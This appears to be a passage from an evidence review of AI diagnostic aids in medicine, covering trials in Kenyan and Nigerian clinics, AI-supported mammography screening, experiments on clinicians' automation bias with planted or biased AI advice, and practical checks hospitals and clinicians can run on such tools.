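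The health workers changed their diagnoses for 41% of patients and their prescriptions for 54%, and nearly all found the feedback helpful. The academic physicians preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own.

Laboratory results did not show a clear benefit either. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not their physician had ordered them. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. The feedback did not significantly increase the number of cases they would have found.

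Missing findings explain only part of this. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its feedback improved only enough to close a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient. Those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

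The physicians in Kano could be wrong too, and the study cannot show an effect on health because nobody used the model's advice to treat patients. The tool and staff also differed from those in the two AI Consult studies. But the Kano study shows that reviewers who read only the notes can see an improvement that a physician who has met the patient does not. Both AI Consult studies relied on such reviewers for their findings about diagnosis.

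### A thousand red alerts

The Kenyan panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424 (92% together), unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 (4%), and neutral in the other 40. GPT-4o based its advice on the notes, so if a decisive finding was missing from them, the advice could look sensible to the panel and still be wrong for the patient.

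The panel then judged whether each officer's response to the alert was justified, and found that 716 responses (72%) were not.

| What the officer did | Alerts | Response judged unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 15 (8%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 487 (85%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 214 (92%) |

Officers ignored 23% of the alerts, not 72%, and most of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed part of the advice. The panel seems to have expected officers to act on all of it. Some officers may have had good reasons not to, such as a patient who could not pay for a test, but a reviewer would know this only if the officer had written it down.

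A review of red alerts can show how often the tool raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a problem. The 2025 study gives some idea of the miss rate. Raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the tool's last response about the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. The colours therefore separate riskier visits from safer ones, but the raters still judged about one in five diagnoses with a green tick to be wrong.

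In three of the 12 patient safety reports during that study, the tool could not have changed the outcome because the necessary detail was never in the record or the patient had left early. In another report, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died. The clinician was in the group without the tool, so the software recorded several red alerts about the heart and lungs but did not show them. Korom and colleagues judged that following these alerts might have prevented the death.

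### Other trials

Little other evidence from 2026 addresses whether language models that help clinicians diagnose also improve patients' health. An emergency department pilot, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, reported safe integration, but clinicians used the tool less and less over four weeks. The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* is a planned American trial with 1,000 intensive care patients, and its main outcome is again a count of medical errors.

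The strongest evidence from patients comes from a different kind of tool, AI that helps radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays). The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, using AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%.

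Some of the cancers that screening finds might never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not by itself show a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (93 cancers). The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18.

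The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The top of the range is an 18% rise, so AI-supported reading met that standard. This supports using AI to save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers. It doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University promises "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

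Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity includes every cancer that screening finds, even harmless ones. Radiologists found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening, and others may be overdiagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

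Reading a mammogram leaves much less room for missing findings than a consultation does. Every woman has the same kind of X-ray for the same reason, and the software looks for a single disease. It receives the whole image, so its input does not depend on what somebody thought to ask or write down. The radiologist sees the same image and can check any area the software marks. A finding can still be missing if, for example, dense tissue hides a tumour or nobody reports that the woman has felt a lump. In a Penda clinic, by contrast, a cough, a headache or a stomach ache could come from dozens of diseases, and the officer's questions determine which findings reach the model. Vital signs are the nearest equivalent to the standard X-ray, because Penda set AI Consult to give a red alert when they are missing.

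## Do clinicians notice when the tool is wrong?

Letting radiologists check the software's marks on a mammogram protects patients only if they recognise the software's mistakes and are willing to disagree with it. Automation bias makes this less likely. Clinicians may follow a wrong suggestion despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or miss something because the tool did not flag it (an error of omission).

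Researchers usually measure automation bias by giving clinicians correct advice on some cases with a known diagnosis and wrong advice on others, then comparing the results. Often no AI is involved. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, for example, participants classified simulated tissue samples by their mix of dark and light cells, with labels from a fictitious AI. The labels were right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, ChatGPT drafted the cases and the wrong recommendations, and a physician checked that each recommendation was right or wrong as intended.

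An AI's real errors tend to occur in hard cases, so if clinicians do badly on those cases, the AI's advice may not be the cause. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* tested an AI that predicts who needs hospital admission, and its interviews suggest that the patients the AI got wrong were also harder for the clinicians. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in cases that most clinicians would get right on their own.

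### Wrong labels and missing marks

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez's review of the study gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

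| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that had a wrong suggestion. But the table doesn't show how they would have done without suggestions. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, so the drop overstates the harm from wrong ones.

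Clinicians also follow bad advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

A 2026 study by Taib and colleagues measured errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers in the British health service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI marks. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Because the same readers worked with and without AI, the drop was caused by using the tool. However, the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many examinations that the AI got wrong.

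### A model that relies on one attribute

In these mammography studies, the software gave a wrong answer or no mark. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians notice when a tool gives one finding far too much weight. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states and showed them vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer meet the body's needs. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways.

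ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* describes three biased models. Regardless of other findings, one gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, another gave a high likelihood of heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the third gave a high likelihood of COPD if the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. The filter is a property of the image rather than the patient, so it resembles the hospital markings that image models learn to use as shortcuts. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and a standard model made the predictions for the other two diseases.

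Every clinician worked through nine vignettes. Two had no AI predictions, to measure baseline accuracy. Three included predictions from the standard model, three included predictions from the biased model, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map (saliency map) of the X-ray. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* and The Hospitalist report these details.

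| Help given | Accuracy | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the loss was in specificity: clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have, as expected, because all three biases pushed towards a diagnosis. A tool can also give a finding too little weight, or a weight in the wrong direction. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of a model that learns to rate women's risk of heart failure as low because doctors underdiagnosed it in the records used for training. Such a model would lead clinicians to miss disease, but the trial did not test this.

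The researchers had designed the heat maps to make the model's flaws easy to spot. Michigan Engineering's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one for a patient who did not have pneumonia. It highlights the collarbones, ribs and spine, all outside the lungs, because the researchers had trained the model to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour had expected them to notice that the model was not working properly and stop relying on it.

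One reason they did not may be that a heat map shows where a model found information but not what it found. To discover the wrong weight, a clinician had to see colour on the spine, realise that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was using age in place of signs of infection. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. Each clinician also saw only three vignettes with the biased model, too few to notice that it gave the same answer for every patient over 80. The trial shows only that heat maps fail, and a plain sentence such as "this estimate is high because the patient is over 80" might have worked better.

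The participants were fairly young (median age 34) and were answering an online survey. They were clinicians who treat such patients, not radiologists, who might have found the heat maps easier to interpret.

### Errors in a language model's advice

Language models give their reasons in words, so physicians don't have to interpret a picture. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians in Pakistan would catch errors in a language model's advice. All 44 had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026, and the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives the details.

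The physicians had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three vignettes. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given the unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unchanged advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

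These averages include the three vignettes with sound advice. If the errors did not affect those, the drop on the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points. The errors could not have misled physicians who never opened the recommendations, so the drop was probably even larger among those who opened them.

The trial had no group without the language model, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Sánchez notes that the course did not prevent automation bias but may have reduced it, since the trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison.

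### When outcomes contradict the tool

Clinicians in a vignette never learn whether the advice was right, but in practice they see what happens to their patients, which could teach them to distrust a bad tool. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with 223 physicians in total. The task was treatment rather than diagnosis, but the tool's error was again a meaningless label.

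Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

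| | Label "high" | Label "low" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | no reason to differ |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | no reason to differ |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (0 to 100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians' own decisions produced outcomes that seemed to confirm the labels. With the working drug, a physician who treated patients at the average rates would see about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover but only 14 of the 30 "low" ones, simply because more of the "high" patients got the drug. To detect the error, the physician had to compare treated "high" patients with treated "low" patients, who recovered at the same rate. With the useless drug, untreated patients recovered as often as treated ones, but physicians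 had little chance to see this because they left only six or seven of the "high" patients untreated.

Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable, or who viewed AI in general more positively, did not follow the labels more closely. Vinas and colleagues measured this only in the first experiment.

The setting was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no information about a patient except the label, so trusting it at first was reasonable. Their ratings after 60 outcomes are harder to defend. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier version that did not describe the labels as coming from an AI, so any official-looking label might have the same effect. They recruited the physicians through an online survey platform and relied on their word that they were doctors.

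A clinic would usually provide less feedback than this experiment did. An officer at Penda Health who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never see that patient again, and many patients recover whatever the diagnosis was.

### What makes an error harder to catch

Inexperience made radiologists more vulnerable in Dratsch's study, and a small study of autism referrals suggests something similar. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool that underlines behaviours in a child's notes that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, counts them and suggests a conclusion. Eleven clinicians who had completed their medical training and ten who had not each reviewed four real cases, two with the tool, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

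| Correct decisions | Without the tool | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 |
| Training completed | 15 of 22 (68%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Leroy and colleagues conclude that trainees are especially prone to automation bias. The 0% figure for trainees comes from four decisions about two children, so it only hints at this. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's notes stating that the child had autism. The tool suggested otherwise, and four of the six clinicians who used it made the wrong decision, but so did three of the six who read the notes without it.

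Experience does not always protect clinicians from missing the tool's errors. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the more experienced clinicians followed the AI more often, though the study had only ten participants. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had worked for more than ten years on average, but none had experience of the invented disease. Experience probably helps most when clinicians know the specific problem well enough to form their own opinion.

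In the autism study, clinicians' confidence was a poor indicator of whether the tool was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, their confidence averaged 1.40 when the tool was wrong and 1.31 when it was right.

Plausible text may also hide errors. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking matters. An endoscopist can check a mark on a screen by looking at that spot, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This fits the trials, but none of them tested it directly. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* provides some evidence against the idea that more text is worse. Radiologists in its experiment did best when GPT-4 explained its diagnosis step by step, rather than giving a diagnosis alone or a list of five, even though the researchers had left its errors in. That result averages over right and wrong advice, so the explanations may have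 made good advice more persuasive without helping radiologists notice bad advice.

Time pressure gives clinicians less opportunity to check the tool's output. *MDEF-AI* lists it among the main causes of automation bias, along with prominent displays and high accuracy, since a tool that is nearly always right gives people little reason to stay alert. An editorial published with Jabbour's trial warned that time pressure would make the problem worse. None of the experiments described here varied the time available, so they can't show how large this effect is.

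Errors are probably hardest to catch when they come from a finding the clinician never saw. In the trials by Jabbour and Qazi, the vignette contained evidence against the wrong advice that a careful reader could find. When a tool treats an unasked question as a "no", nothing in front of the clinician contradicts the resulting probability, so the clinician has to realise that nobody asked the question.

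Diagnostic tools often work from partial information. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, an AI listed ten possible diseases for each of 16 vignettes that contained only the history and vital signs. Eight of the lists omitted the correct disease. A clinician who treats one of those eight lists as complete makes an error of omission by failing to consider the correct disease before ordering tests.

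### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians can also trust a tool too little. In the autism study, clinicians who had completed their training made the wrong decision in seven of the 16 cases where the tool was right. Leroy and colleagues suspect that healthy scepticism had become excessive. But there were few decisions, and the clinicians may have found those cases difficult.

Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies find that people distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. This may partly explain why physicians with GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone in the trial by Goh and colleagues. The researchers proposed that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but did not test this. Kenyan clinical officers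 also ignored some of their tool's red alerts, although a panel considered most of the advice sound.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur in the same clinic, so telling clinicians to be more sceptical may do harm. Suppose a tool is right for 90 of 100 patients. A physician who always accepts its advice gets 90 right. Another physician rejects eight of the ten wrong suggestions and replaces each with the right diagnosis, but also rejects 18 of the 90 correct ones and gets those patients wrong, for a total of 80 right. With a tool this accurate, rejecting advice improves accuracy only if the physician rejects wrong advice at more than nine times the rate of correct advice.

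### Loss of unaided skill

To catch a tool's errors, clinicians must be able to diagnose without it. The main evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspected ones on the screen. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

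Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to such software performed without it. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjustment for other differences between the patients.

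Medical Economics describes this loss of skill as already documented. Sánchez is more cautious, which seems right for a single before-and-after study. The centres did not choose at random which examinations to do without AI, so the later patients may have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. Something else may also have changed between the two periods. Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully when working without the software, a habit that could be easier to reverse. Three months of data cannot show whether the effect lasts.

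It is unknown whether this applies to general diagnosis. Unlike finding a growth on a screen, which depends on attention, diagnosing a headache depends on knowing what to ask and how much each answer counts. Sánchez's search found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after they had used AI.

### From planted errors to practice

The tools in these experiments were wrong far more often than a clinic would tolerate. In Dratsch's study, radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30% of the test mammograms, and in Qazi's, the altered advice was wrong in half the vignettes.

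An AI can have a high error rate even when researchers haven't planted any errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used 21 randomly chosen X-ray examinations from an Australian hospital to test an AI that had worked well in the laboratory. It was right on only 12 of them. Its feedback generally made radiographers more accurate, but not when the AI was wrong. All participants trusted the AI less by the end, so people can become warier of a tool that is often wrong.

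Studies that plant errors exaggerate how often clinicians get wrong advice, but they may understate how often clinicians follow it when they get it. People have more reason to stop checking a tool that is rarely wrong, and planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* used extreme advice so that its results would be a lower limit on how often physicians follow dangerous recommendations. However, participants in an online survey know that no patient will suffer, and may check less carefully than they would at work.

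Jabbour's figures suggest roughly how common errors must be to cancel the benefit. Without heat maps, clinicians gained 2.9 points from the standard model and lost 11.3 from the biased one, so they would do worse on average than with no AI if more than about 20% of predictions came from the biased model. With heat maps, the limit is about 33%. Both estimates assume that the gain and loss per patient stay the same whatever the mix, which they may not. A tool can also improve the average while harming one group, for example if it overdiagnoses pneumonia in all patients over 80 but they make up only 10% of patients.

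In the review of an earlier version of the tool, used in ordinary care at Penda's clinics, potentially harmful advice was much rarer than in the experiments, but officers adopted at least part of it in 58% of the visits where it occurred. The review had no comparison group working without the tool, so some officers may have planned the same treatment anyway.

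## What should clinicians and hospitals check?

To check whether a tool had the right findings and weighed them properly, a clinician has to go back to the findings. The six steps below are one way to do this, though none of the trials described here tested all six together. "Tested" means researchers tried the step with clinicians, and "indirect" means the evidence comes from experiments on the tools.

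| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Record a diagnosis before reading the tool's | Tested, with mixed results |
| 2. Sort the important findings into present, absent and never asked | Indirect |
| 3. Identify the finding the suggestion depends on, and ask what would follow without it | Indirect |
| 4. List the findings the suggestion leaves unexplained | Expert opinion |
| 5. Rule out the dangerous alternative | Expert opinion |
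| 6. Set a time to reconsider | Expert opinion |

### An invented case

In this invented example, an 82-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department after three days of worsening breathlessness. She has a slight cough, no fever and crackling sounds at the base of both lungs, where a chest X-ray shows hazy shadows. The tool puts pneumonia at 70%, heart failure at 20% and everything else at 10%, mainly because of her age. Nobody has recorded whether her legs are swollen.

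Physicians can write down their own diagnosis, such as "pneumonia or heart failure", before opening the tool's answer. Trials give little reason to expect this to make the diagnosis more accurate. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did slightly better if they saw the advice first. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which early suggestions helped and late ones hardly did. But the note shows later whether the tool changed the physician's mind, which a hospital needs to know when it looks for errors. Patients may also prefer this order. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician formed an opinion before looking at the AI's output.

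Next, the physician sorts the findings that could distinguish pneumonia from heart failure into known and unknown. Fever is known to be absent because a nurse took the patient's temperature. Leg swelling is unknown, whatever the tool's form shows, because nobody has looked. The physician examines the legs and finds both swollen to the knee. Ling's experiment supports this step indirectly, since supplying one well-chosen missing finding often corrected a language model's diagnosis, but it did not involve clinicians.

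The physician changes the age to 60 and runs the case again to see how much the suggestion depends on age. The table assumes that swelling of both legs is three times as common in heart failure as in the other conditions.

| Findings entered | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 82, legs not mentioned | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Age 82, both legs swollen | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Age 60, legs not mentioned | 40% | 40% | 20% |
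| Age 60, both legs swollen | 22% | 67% | 11% |

Adding the leg swelling does not change the leading diagnosis, because the tool still gives her age too much weight. Old age makes both diseases more likely, so it is a poor reason to rate pneumonia 3.5 times as likely as heart failure. With both faults corrected, heart failure is three times as likely as pneumonia. The last row is approximate, because probabilities for a 60-year-old do not exactly fit an 82-year-old.

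Liao and colleagues found invalid weights in language models by deleting findings, which they could do because they controlled everything the models received. A physician often can't change the age in a tool that reads it from the hospital's records, but can ask which findings would be surprising if the patient had the second disease on the list. If a tool ranks pneumonia first and heart failure second for a woman with breathlessness, crackles and hazy shadows, all three findings are also common in heart failure, so almost nothing except her age favours pneumonia.

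Pneumonia also leaves the swollen legs unexplained. The patient could still have it, because an infection can bring on heart failure and both may be present. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) advises clinicians to investigate further if a tool's output contradicts their intuition. Even when the physician's first impression agreed with the tool, listing the findings that the diagnosis doesn't explain can raise a doubt.

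The dangerous alternatives here are a clot in the lung and a heart attack. The physician orders a heart tracing and a blood test for damage to the heart muscle, and assesses the risk of a clot. One swollen leg would have pointed towards a clot in a leg vein, so a form that records only "leg swelling: yes" leaves out an important detail. A low probability of either condition does not justify skipping these checks, as the earlier calculation about headaches showed.

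Finally, the physician starts treatment for heart failure and writes down when to look again and what would change the diagnosis: "Review in four hours. If she is no better or has a fever, reconsider pneumonia and a clot." The review should start from the findings, not the last diagnosis. The Swiss team that missed a patient's necrotising fasciitis reconsidered overnight but moved from one wrong diagnosis to another.

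### Prompts and second opinions

Software can encourage clinicians to check automated diagnoses, but it can backfire. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, note that attempts to reduce over-reliance on AI have had mixed results. Some appear to have increased it by implying that the AI was better suited to the task than it was.

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether who carries the responsibility affects the quality of diagnosis. They randomly divided licensed physicians into four groups and analysed results from 96 of them, 24 in each group. For each of ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, physicians gave a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. They could revise their diagnosis if it differed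 from GPT-5.2's.

| What the group was told | Correct final diagnoses | Mismatch between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Physician and AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| A reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.04 |

The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with saying nothing (plausible range 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no clear difference. Telling them they were equally responsible made their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Their accuracy also fell, but that could be due to chance. Physicians revised their diagnoses more often in both the reminder and equal-responsibility groups, so the reminder's benefit did not come simply from more revision.

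It is unclear why the reminder worked. The other two responsibility groups also saw a prompt before they finalised a diagnosis, so the wording may have mattered as much as the timing. Liu and Wu did not report results separately for cases where GPT-5.2 was right and cases where it was wrong, so the reminder may have helped physicians reject bad advice, accept good advice or both. The calibration figures are also hard to interpret. The paper defines the mismatch for a wrong diagnosis as the physician's confidence in it. If the average is over individual cases, a mismatch of 0.04 would mean that physicians had almost no confidence in the 28% of diagnoses they got wrong.

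Another randomised trial tested warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors for three of the vignettes. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). These physicians saw both cues together, so we can't tell from this trial how much the traffic light contributed.

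Neither method deals well with a missing finding. If the 82-year-old's physician had also settled on pneumonia, the responsibility reminder would not have appeared, because it appears only when the physician and the tool disagree. Three more models would have read the same record, which left out the swollen legs, and might all have given the tool a green light.

### When an explanation helps

In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues described in the previous section, radiologists did best with step-by-step explanations. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

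| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The figures for the ranked list refer to its first diagnosis, and the ranges cover cases with right and wrong explanations. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

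Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians to spot the model's errors. The table only partly supports this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. They did better with step-by-step reasoning partly because they followed correct advice more often and GPT-4 made fewer mistakes in that format. They still did better with it after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but this comparison left out the cases where the format was most likely to matter.

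The ranked list did worst. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that readers see five named diseases as a complete set and stop thinking of others. But the first diagnosis on the list was wrong in only seven cases, so the 63–80% figure is a rough estimate. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

Explanations can also include sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. In their study, 46 physicians answered each question, saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could then revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of 521 right answers to wrong ones.

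| Situation | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Apparent support from a citation was, overall, a useful sign that CORA's answer was right. CORA was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians who rated them saw support, and on 66% of the rest. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians who had been right abandoned their correct answer. The citation may not have caused all of these changes, because physicians who already find an answer convincing may be more likely to see support for it. The numbers in the second row are also small.

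Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) go further in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, arguing that users should not ask language models for their reasons at all. They argue that the displayed reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and that its humanlike form encourages people to defer to it. They accept that step-by-step reasoning can make the answer more accurate. Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and the radiology results don't show that displayed reasoning increases deference, at least compared with a diagnosis alone. But their point that the displayed reasons may be false still holds.

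An explanation helps most when it contains something the clinician can check against the patient or the source, such as the fever that GPT-4 wrongly reported in one vignette. It persuades without helping if every statement in it is true but does not distinguish one disease from another. For the 82-year-old, the tool might cite crackles and shadows on the X-ray as evidence of pneumonia. She has both, but they fit heart failure equally well. An explanation built from the record also cannot cite leg swelling that nobody entered.

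### Before the tool goes live

A physician who sees a few suggestions a day is unlikely to notice that a tool overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80. The hospital can detect this by comparing the tool's answers with the final diagnoses of many patients. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool and checked it for bias, and whether they will test or adjust it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. For imaging tools, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) also tells clinicians to confirm that the training and test data match their patients, the body part being imaged and the equipment used.

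A hospital can go further with a silent trial, in which the tool runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one that revealed a serious failure in a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on the original data but only 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

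The researchers first suspected that the new patients were too different, since they were younger and more of them had a blocked right kidney. Adding age and kidney side to the model barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. After retraining, the model reached about 0.91 in a second silent trial. A physician could hardly have guessed the cause by looking at the images, and no infant's treatment depended on the model in the meantime.

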